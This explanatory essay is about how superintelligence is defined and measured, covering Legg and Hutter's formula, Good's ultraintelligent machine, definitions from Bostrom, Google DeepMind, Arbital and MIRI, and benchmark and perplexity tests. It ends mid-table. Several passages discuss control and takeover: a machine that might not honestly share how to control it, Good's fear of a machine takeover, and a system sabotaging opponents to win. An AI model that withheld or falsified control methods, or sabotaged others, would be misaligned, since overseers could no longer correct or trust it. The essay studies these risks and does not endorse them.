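# Superintelligence as performance beyond every human, and whether its interests would match humanity's

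## Background on intelligence, goals and the origin of the question

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability at which a system would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but the term appears in draft laws, company announcements and resignation statements, usually with a warning. The September 2026 CBS News article *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* defines the term by performance on cognitive tasks and, a few paragraphs later, reports the fear that people could lose control of such a system.

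The definition of superintelligence covers only what a system is able to do, not what it tends to do, so it is not obvious that people should fear a system that meets it. Whether they should depends largely on what the system would aim for, and discussing that requires a few terms.

### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Psychologists have never agreed on a single definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten well-known definitions from psychologists. All ten concern an individual dealing with some environment or problem. Most mention success or something like it, which implies a goal, although the psychologists rarely specify which one. The definitions also emphasize learning and adaptation, which implies that the individual cannot know in advance what it will face. Legg and Hutter summarize intelligence as a measure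 of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a dog or a program.

They illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. A correct guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, one head is the best guess, and a trivial program that always guesses one will do as well as anybody. But if each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, the best guess is two. The trivial program keeps guessing one, while a more intelligent player notices the pattern after some rounds and switches.

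Legg and Hutter also turned their sentence into a formula. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is capped. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. No computer can calculate K in general, so the formula is a definition and not yet a usable test. Two of its features also apply to the informal idea. A high score requires success in very many situations, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else scores low. The formula also works the same way whatever earns the reward, so a high score is compatible with rewards for many different things.

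This notion of intelligence is narrower than the everyday one, for example in how it treats knowledge. In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed, and Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. A library holds more facts than any of its readers but cannot use them. An agent may need to know a great deal to succeed, but its knowledge counts only so far as the agent can use it.

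Consciousness is not a requirement either. Legg and Hutter treat it as relevant only if it makes a measurable difference to performance, though they do not deny that it exists. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) hold that a machine could reshape the world according to its preferences without being conscious, and they point to chess programs, which already pursue a goal in this modest sense. The modest sense is enough for predicting what a system will do, although some readers will object that a thing with no feelings cannot really prefer anything. Whether the system is conscious matters a great deal for other questions, such as what people would owe it.

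The most important confusion to avoid here is between intelligence and good character. Calling somebody intelligent often suggests good sense or even wisdom. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, stresses that he means only efficiency and skill at working out which means will achieve a given end. A skilled swindler can be intelligent in this sense. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) goes further and argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. That is a substantive claim, and people dispute it. The narrow definition keeps either side from settling the dispute through word choice, but enough skill at reasoning could still turn out to make an agent good.

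### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. Suppose a woman takes driving lessons so that she can take her father to his hospital appointments. Passing the driving test is an instrumental goal, and her father's health is a final goal, or close to one. If a clinic that could treat him opened next door to his home, she could give up the lessons without losing anything she cared about, but she would still want him to be well.

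A high score on a test is good evidence that an AI system can do the task it was set, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with the same skill if nobody had set the task, or if the task got in the way of another goal it was pursuing. Similarly, a driving instructor who sees a pupil only in lessons can judge fairly well how good a driver she is, but has very little evidence of why she is learning, since an equally skilled pupil might be preparing to drive a getaway car.

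### How a current AI model gets its abilities and dispositions

Most leading AI systems today are built around a large language model, a network with a vast set of adjustable numbers. The model gains its abilities through training rather than hand-coding. Developers start with random numbers, feed in a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, and have the model predict each next word or piece of a word. After every batch of guesses, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to make the right words more probable. Good prediction is demanding, because a system that cannot do a sum, for example, will have trouble predicting the figure at the end of it. In 2007, Legg and Hutter discussed a related idea, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney's proposal to test machines on how far they can compress text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. The best programs of the time needed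 about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can draw on general knowledge and the logic of an argument, needed about 1. Critics doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose intelligence, but the language models of the 2020s have considerably weakened that doubt.

A model with this training alone will continue whatever text it receives, in whatever voice the opening suggests, whether a physician's or a crank's. Developers then train it by reward. The model produces answers, which are scored by human raters, by another model that imitates the raters, or by an automatic check of whether a program runs or a sum is correct. The algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This stage adds ability, especially in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results. It also shapes dispositions,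 such as whether the model declines certain requests or keeps at a long task. Legg and Hutter compare reward with the training of an animal, whose goal is in a narrow sense always the treat and in a broader sense whichever trick earns it. The comparison only partly applies to real models, because Legg and Hutter stipulate that their agent's goal is to maximise reward, while in a real model the reward is a signal that changes the numbers. Developers have to find out afterwards what the model aims at, if it aims at anything stable.

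### From the "ultraintelligent machine" to superintelligence

The worry predates all of these methods. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning by Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Turing added that even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, they should as a species "feel greatly humbled".

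The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, took the thought further. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings", he added, but he did not explain how to do this.

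Good made his best-known statement six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could presumably do the same, until human intelligence had fallen far behind. Good concluded that people would not need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

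Good's claim that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably result seems too strong, because a machine could be better than every human designer while each further improvement was smaller or harder to achieve than the last. But neither the definition nor the condition Good attached to his conclusion depends on the explosion. He concluded that the machine would be the last necessary invention, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

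Good's sentence mentions both ability and docility, but only ability follows from his definition. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at working out how to control machines like itself. The definition doesn't guarantee that it would share the answer, or that its answer would be honest, so Good had to assume this separately. The assumption is peculiar because a machine that volunteers the means of its own control is already largely under control. It would have to be fairly docile before people could get its help in controlling it further.

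Later writers have often dropped the condition. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI, complains that quotations of the passage almost always leave it out. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, for example, ends the quotation just before the word "provided". This is surprising because MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) has long been among the organisations most worried about control. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, kept the condition but thought that Good had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequences. He thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

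Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a forecast that looks better now that neural networks dominate the field. He eventually reversed his view on whether the machine would be good for people. Barrat obtained a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, writing of himself in the third person, suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". His only stated reason was that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. This is hardly a worked-out argument, but it shows that he did not think the docility condition could be taken for granted.

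Good's word "ultraintelligent" did not catch on. Vinge used "superintelligence" in passing in 1993, and most later definitions of that term descend from Bostrom's. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and leaves open what it would be made of and whether it would be conscious. Most of the essay is about how many operations per second a brain performs, which Bostrom put between 10^14 and 10^17, and when computers would catch up. He discussed motives only briefly, near the end. He called it "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee that a superintelligence would be obedient, or at least harmless, and he expected people to build one with or without that guarantee.

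By 2014, the focus had shifted toward what a superintelligence might want and how people could control it. Bostrom's book that year, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, spent much of its length on these questions and brought the subject to general readers. Good's older definition is still in use. When CBS News explained superintelligence in September 2026, its reporter used that definition and, like many others, left out what Good said about docility.

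Good's sentence raises two questions that remain open. The first is what would count as surpassing people, including which people, at which tasks, and by how much. The second is whether something that surpassed us would want what we want.

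## What it means to outperform every human

Whether a machine outperforms every human depends on the choice of people, tasks and margin, and on what resources each side gets. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar problem with definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the lower bar of matching people across most cognitive tasks. Test results are easy to read, but performance-based definitions don't specify which tests to run, how to combine the scores or what counts as a pass, so whoever claims success has to make those choices.

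### The four choices

A superintelligence could be compared with a typical person, the best person at each task, or people working together. Bostrom's wording has shifted. In 1998 he compared a superintelligence with the best human brains, and he did so again in a 2009 piece for Edge. His 2014 book, as quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" could mean typical humans here, although his earlier versions suggest that he still meant the best ones. The choice of standard makes a large difference. Most people cannot prove a new theorem, a few can, and no single person could design an airliner and get it certified, which companies do regularly.

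Bostrom has also described the range of tasks in several ways: "practically every field" in 1998, "every significant cognitive domain" in 2009 and "virtually all domains of interest" in 2014. Other writers ask for all tasks, or only for most. Requiring all tasks would disqualify a system for one trivial exception, while requiring most could let through a system with a crippling weakness. The definition also depends on what counts as a cognitive task. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) requires the ability to learn new skills and to recognise when to ask a person for help, but not physical work such as cooking in a stranger's kitchen.

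The margin is easy to overlook, because a system that beats the best person by a hair and one that makes competition pointless both "outperform every human". Some apparently precise definitions don't separate the two. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to beat groups of experts in every family of tasks by a standardized margin m, and suggests a threshold of 2. The formula is

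m = average lead / (s / √n)

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is how much the lead varies from task to task. Suppose the system leads by one point on average and s is ten points. With 25 tasks, m is only 0.5. With 400 tasks, m is 2 and the system passes, although its lead is still one point. The formula measures how confident the tester can be that there is a lead, which is useful, but it does not measure whether the lead is great.

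Finally, performance depends on time, tools and the number of people or copies at work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that education and technology keep making people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They therefore compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, limited to the technology of 2010.

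### A worked example

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi are the only people in the world, and the only cognitive tasks are proofs, persuasion and planning. All three people take a test on each task, marked out of 100, and so do three AI systems called Steady, Champion and Lopsided.

| | Proofs | Persuasion | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 60 | 63.3 |
| Ben | 50 | 85 | 55 | 63.3 |
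| Chi | 45 | 50 | 80 | 58.3 |
| Best person at each task | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| Steady | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Champion | 92 | 88 | 83 | 87.7 |
| Lopsided | 99 | 99 | 30 | 76 |

Steady has a better average than any of the three people and beats each of them at two of the three tasks. But it isn't the best at any task, since Ana writes better proofs, Ben is more persuasive and Chi plans better. So it is true that "whichever person you pick, Steady beats them at most tasks", but false that "at most tasks, Steady beats every person". The claims sound alike, so it would be easy to report the first as if it were the second.

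An average score has the same weakness. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, average ten abilities that each count for 10%, so a system with full marks on nine and nothing on the tenth would score 90%. This suits their purpose of tracking progress toward the versatility of a well-educated adult. But it couldn't show that a system had passed every human, because a system can have a high average even if somebody is better at every task.

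Champion beats every person at every task by two or three points. If Ana, Ben and Chi team up and give each task to whoever is best at it, they score 90, 85 and 80, and Champion still wins. To beat it, they would need to improve each other's work. For example, Chi might spot a gap in Ana's proof, and together they might reach 94. Real groups sometimes manage this and sometimes do worse than their best member, so we can't tell from individual scores whether Champion would beat the team.

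Whether Champion is a superintelligence depends on the definition. It meets Morris and colleagues' top level, which requires only that a system outperform 100% of people. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would call it only a "full" AGI. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he sets full AGI at or above the level of top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, and he reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise. Someone using Aguirre's terms could therefore announce an "AGI" that other people would call a superintelligence.

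A hypothetical system called Lopsided is better than every human at proofs and persuasion but worse than every human at planning. It is superhuman at most of the tasks, two out of three, but that count depends on how the tasks are divided. If examiners replaced the planning test with ten separate tests, for planning a budget, a journey and so on, Lopsided could fail ten tests out of twelve without having changed. It also matters which task is the exception. A system could run a research programme despite writing poor sonnets, but if it couldn't plan, it would probably need a person to run the programme.

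### How the main definitions choose

Morris and colleagues, who also worked mostly at Google DeepMind, classify AI systems by generality (narrow or general) and by performance. The performance levels rise from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile), "Expert" (the 90th) and "Exceptional" (the 99th) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Above "Emerging", systems are compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of English speakers. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. A general system at the superhuman level is an artificial superintelligence. *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, adopts this standard.

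*Superintelligent*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, which covers AI alignment, instead grades performance within a single domain. The lowest grade is subhuman, meaning worse than most people, and the next is par-human, meaning about as good as most people. A weakly superhuman system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman one beats all humans by a significant margin. The highest grade is optimal, meaning that no improvement is possible. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

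Arbital adds a test of whether people could ever know better than the system. Nobody without inside information can reliably predict that Microsoft's share price will rise by 20% over the next six months, because traders would already have bought the shares if the rise were predictable. Similarly, a superintelligence might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no person or group should be able to tell in advance that its estimate will be 10% too low. If a person can think of a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one she expects it to follow, she should doubt her prediction. Arbital does not claim that such a system would be all-knowing or all-powerful, and compares it with a supernova, which is only finitely hot but would still burn through any protective suit.

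MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish "smarter-than-human" AI from superintelligence in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A smarter-than-human AI must do better than the most competent humans in a fair comparison across a wide range of difficult tasks, though top humans may still win at a few. A superintelligence must vastly outstrip human intelligence, and they assume that neither individuals nor real-world groups could compete with it in any domain of practical importance.

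Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean prediction and steering, as they explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the same supplement. They compare the word to "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have hardly any parts in common, but people can call both engines because both turn some other kind of energy into motion. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares count anything as intelligent to the extent that it anticipates what will happen (prediction) or brings about particular outcomes (steering).

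Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes there is an 80% chance of rain. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, an honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Pretending to be certain of rain earns 0.8 on average, so this rule rewards overconfidence. If her score is the logarithm of that probability, she loses infinitely many points if she claims to be certain of rain and the day is dry, and she gets the best average score by forecasting 80%. A tester can use a rule like this to rank a machine against every human forecaster without considering what any of them wants.

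Whether someone has steered well depends on their goal. Suppose Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob likes pineapple and hates pepperoni. If a pineapple pizza arrives, Bob has steered well and Alice has made a mistake. A fair comparison of steering therefore has to give people and the machine the same goal, and the result shows what the machine can achieve when it pursues that goal.

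The table places these definitions on the four choices.

| Definition | Comparator | Range | Margin | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans", not specified further | Virtually all domains of interest | Great | Not specified |
| Arbital | Every human and, for estimates, every human group | All cognitive domains | Significant, or optimal performance | Not specified |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every adult who has the skill | Most non-physical tasks | Any | Not specified |
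| Keep the Future Human | Collective human expertise | All domains | Far beyond people | Greater speed can count as outperforming |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It | Individuals and real-world groups | All domains of practical importance | So vast that people cannot compete | Whatever real groups have |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Reliably better, and about ten times faster or more | The experts get ten years and 2010 technology |

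Four of the six definitions compare the system with groups, which readers who have only heard "smarter than any human" may not expect. Google DeepMind also raised its standard between two papers that Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote. The 2023 paper compares a system with individuals, while the 2026 report compares it with large groups of experts. Genewein and colleagues explain that they set a high bar to avoid having to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives. They concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence.

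### Chess engines, companies and fast minds

Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player, but nobody in this debate thinks it is a superintelligence in the full sense, because it only plays chess. Morris and colleagues list it as "Superhuman Narrow AI", and Erler and Müller report that Bostrom calls such systems "domain-specific" superintelligence. The stock market is another example. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it predicts short-term share prices across a huge number of companies far better than any individual does, but it predicts little else.

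Read literally, a definition that requires a large margin over humans at every task makes superintelligence impossible, because people already reach the maximum score at some tasks, such as adding two small numbers. Similarly, a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly never loses, so no machine could outperform her. The phrase "virtually all" avoids the problem by allowing exceptions. Arbital's "optimal" grade is a neater solution, because it requires a margin only where there is room for one. But Arbital also notes that a superintelligence determined to win a real game might sabotage its opponent. It might therefore outperform even a perfect human player if the task is to win by any means available, rather than only to choose squares on a grid.

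A large company can do many things that no individual can, but whether that makes it superintelligent depends on what it is compared with. If the comparison includes groups of people, the company is not superintelligent, more or less by definition, since it is such a group. If the comparison is with the best individual, the company might qualify at building airliners, but it would fail wherever speed matters. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee who steps in reacts no faster than anybody else would, and any cleverness the company adds went into its procedures months or years before.

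Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the first as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Companies and the scientific community are existing cognitive systems, so they cannot meet this standard merely by being large. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. This difference is modeled on the one between people and other animals, since a chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still not learn algebra.

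The three forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* points out that ten people looking for the same fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person would, while one person working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time. A group does best when a task splits into parts that its members can do at the same time. Bostrom calls these differences in direct reach. He thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually bring about the others. For instance, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. This seems plausible, but it assumes that ordinary thinking, given enough time, can invent a superior kind, and nobody has shown that.

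An ordinary human mind running a thousand times faster than usual would get through ten years of thought in under four days. Whether it outperforms other people depends on how much time or thinking a test allows. If everyone has a week to finish, it can study the subject first and will beat most people at most things, but if everyone gets the same amount of thinking, however long that takes by the clock, it will do only as well as an average person.

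It would also fall well short of Genewein and colleagues' standard. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 years of work, and the system has to beat them in about a year. In that year, the fast mind would do 1,000 years of thinking, and not at expert level. It wouldn't have to coordinate with colleagues, but that seems unlikely to make up a hundredfold difference.

Thousands of cooperating AI copies come closer. Ten thousand copies of an expert-level system, each running at ten times human speed, would match the experts' 100,000 years of work in one year. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies running in parallel. Oddly, a company might then turn a system into a superintelligence by renting more computers, without improving the model.

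It is unclear how much the extra copies would help. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported an informal count, based on four lists of important advances, in which the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed poor organisation and the difficulty of getting new work noticed, while others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The reader did not share the data, so the count is weak evidence, but the disagreement matters for AI. Copies can share what they have learned quickly and exactly, which would help if poor organisation is what slows research. If the remaining problems are just harder, copies will run into the same difficulty as people. Identical copies may also share the same blind spots, so even ten thousand copies of Steady might never find the proof that Ana finds.

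### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Some critics think phrases like "beyond every human" treat intelligence as a single quantity, like height. Aguirre himself thinks "human level" is a poor concept, for two reasons. People differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of cognitive work, so there is no one human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, which may go together differently in machines than in people, so an AI system will be far above people in some respects while still below them in others.

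*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and objects to using people as the yardstick. People can do only some of the tasks worth doing, and focusing on "human-level" results risks limiting tests to those tasks. The number of possible skills is also effectively unlimited, so nobody could test them all. The paper proposes measuring how quickly a system can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot.

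The best reply is that "outperforms every human at every task" does not need a single scale. Champion scores higher than the best person at proofs, persuasion and planning, and one can see this without deciding how many points of persuasion a point of proof is worth. Champion would also come out ahead on any weighted average. Whether Steady beats Ana, however, depends on the weights. With equal weights, Steady wins by 70 to 63.3, but if proofs count for three-quarters of the total and the other two tasks for an eighth each, Ana wins by 80 to 70. So the objection undermines claims that Steady is "more intelligent" than Ana, but it does not affect the claim about Champion.

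The reply also deals with Aguirre's two problems. Human abilities vary, so it is hard to say what matching people would mean, but a system that beats the best person at each task has beaten everyone else too. Its abilities can be very uneven, as long as it outperforms every person even at its weakest task. In this respect superintelligence is a clearer idea than AGI, although it is much further from anyone's experience.

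But the reply is less convincing for "virtually all" and "greatly", which appear in the usual definitions. Saying that a system's failures are few or unimportant requires counting or weighing tasks, and Lopsided's ten failed planning tests show how arbitrary the counting can be. "Greatly" requires a measure of distance, while task-by-task comparison gives only a ranking. One partial solution is to compare the system's lead with the gap between the best person and an average professional. Another is to ask how often the system would lose if the contest were repeated. But it's not obvious how to do either for general wisdom, which Bostrom included in his 1998 definition, since people often can't agree on which of two advisers is wiser.

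Definitions built on a single scale are more vulnerable to the objection. Genewein and colleagues place AGI and superintelligence on the continuum of Legg and Hutter's formula, though they don't use it literally and acknowledge that real systems may be jagged, with uneven strengths and weaknesses. Still, the formula gives a weighted average, and a system with a very high average could still fail to beat people at the particular tasks they care about. To rule that out, the definition has to rely on its comparison with tens of thousands of experts on virtually all tasks.

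Yudkowsky and Soares are impatient with this criticism. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they reply that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. They are right that a machine could be dangerous before anyone agrees on a definition of intelligence. But anyone who proposes to ban superintelligence, or promises to build it, must be able to say whether Champion or Lopsided would count.

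## How one could tell that a system had passed every human

Nobody could compare a machine with every living person at every cognitive task, so a claim that a system had surpassed them all would have to rest on a simpler measure. The main candidates are a formula that covers all possible tasks, tests that people have also taken, and a score for how well a model predicts text.

### Universal intelligence

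Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence formula is the most ambitious candidate. It adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment a computer could simulate. The reward in each environment is at most 1 and is multiplied by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that prefer the simpler pattern, so they give simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their emphasis on a wide range of environments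 but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the mathematics.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. To show that a 900-bit program for an environment is the shortest, a tester would have to rule out every shorter one. She could try running them all, but some would run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. She can only lower her estimate of K when a shorter program finishes and turns out to produce the environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and try to approximate it. Legg and Hutter had already suggested approximating it by generating programs at random, treating each as an environment, and weighting the agent's results by program length.

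The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language. A description of chess is very short in a language with a built-in command for chess, but might take pages in another. Suppose chess and farming are the only environments, and they take 3 and 6 bits to describe. An agent that earns the full reward at chess and nothing at farming scores 1/8, while an agent with the opposite talents scores 1/64. A reference machine that swaps the two lengths also swaps the scores, so the farming agent ranks higher.

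One machine can imitate another using a fixed program, so switching machines adds at most that program's length to any K. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. But a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30, and Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how severe the effect can be. For an arbitrary way of behaving, they constructed a measure that gives great weight to one environment. This environment acts normally until the agent departs from the chosen behaviour, and then gives no reward ever again.

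With a measure like this, any behaviour a computer can carry out can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original measure, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". A sensible tester would not use their construction, which is contrived, but to exclude it on principle she would need to know which reference machine is the natural one, and they thought no answer was in sight.

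Even a perfect calculation of the score on an agreed machine would not show that a system had passed every human. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The ability to run a drug trial or negotiate a treaty would therefore barely affect the score. Legg and Hutter also don't know how well people would score. Much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, so they wonder whether people might do no better than some existing learning algorithms.

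### Tests that people have also taken

Most claims about how AI systems compare with people come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The human baseline is the score of a group of people who took the same test. A system that beats the baseline has outscored those people, or often only their average, and how much the result shows depends on who they were.

A system could beat sixty randomly chosen people, a respectable number for a baseline, and still lose to millions of others. If 5% of all people could beat it, the chance that none of them would be in the sample is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Beating all sixty is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than one person in twenty could win, but one in twenty is still about 400 million people. To rule out even one person in a million with the same confidence, a tester would need a random sample of about three million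 people.

It is much cheaper to recruit the best people directly, which works well in fields such as chess that already rank their players. In most fields, though, nobody knows who is best, and the best person may not want to spend a week on a benchmark. Experts may also perform far worse than they do at work when they have an hour to answer unfamiliar questions without their usual tools.

The tasks are also a sample, and one that predicts people's other abilities may not predict a machine's. People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others, a correlation that the psychologist Charles Spearman called the "g-factor". A few hours of puzzles can therefore reveal something about how a person will do at other tasks. Legg and Hutter warn that a computer could get a respectable IQ with just a collection of programs for completing number series, matching shapes and solving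 verbal analogies, while being close to useless at anything else. Current language models are far more general than that, but a tester still can't assume that their abilities correlate as people's do.

Short tasks also hide unreliability. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time looks excellent on a test of single steps. But if a project takes a hundred steps and any uncorrected error ruins it, the system will succeed only about 37% of the time. A human expert who makes more mistakes but notices and repairs them could easily do better.

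A benchmark stops being informative once scores approach the top. Two systems that score 99 out of 100 may differ enormously in ability, and if the best human also scores 99, the test can't show whether either system greatly outperforms her. Errors in the answer key make a test unreliable at lower scores too. If ten answers out of a hundred are wrong, an honest expert will score about 90, and a system that scores 97 has probably seen the key or learned to predict the examiners' answers. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that the benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by about GPT-4. New benchmarks can replace them, but then old and new models can't be compared on a single scale.

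The Turing test has no such ceiling, but it measures resemblance to people, which is a poor guide to whether a system has surpassed them. A judge questions a person and a machine by text and tries to tell them apart, so a machine does better if it hides how fast it can do arithmetic. Legg and Hutter mention a contest in which judges took a human for a machine, one of them explaining that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

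Unsolved problems make a better test. If a mathematical question has been open for decades, the baseline is everyone who has seriously tried to answer it, including the best people and any groups they formed. OpenAI has been posing such problems to its models for more than a year. Pachocki reports that one model "started producing groundbreaking results", and that answers to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about appeared one after another in a single chat thread. These are a company's claims about its own product, but outsiders can check a proof. A result is more impressive if many people had worked hard on the problem, since some questions stay open mainly because few people care about them. A list of solved problems also does not show how many the model failed to solve.

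### Perplexity

Pachocki's essay proposes measuring models by perplexity, which doesn't depend on any list of tasks. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it did not see in training, and a lower score means better predictions. Pachocki wants companies to compare their models this way and to agree on limits to development based partly on the results.

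To calculate perplexity, the tester takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, reverses the sign and averages the results. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. The perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of this average.

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 2 bits. The perplexity is 2² = 4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens each time. One needs to know the base to interpret a log-perplexity, because with natural logarithms it would be 1.39 instead of 2, although the perplexity would still be 4.

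OpenAI measured its models on its internal codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of company code that the models did not train on. The table shows the log-perplexities from Pachocki's essay. The middle column converts them, assuming they use natural logarithms, which are standard in machine learning.

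| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if the logarithms are natural | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

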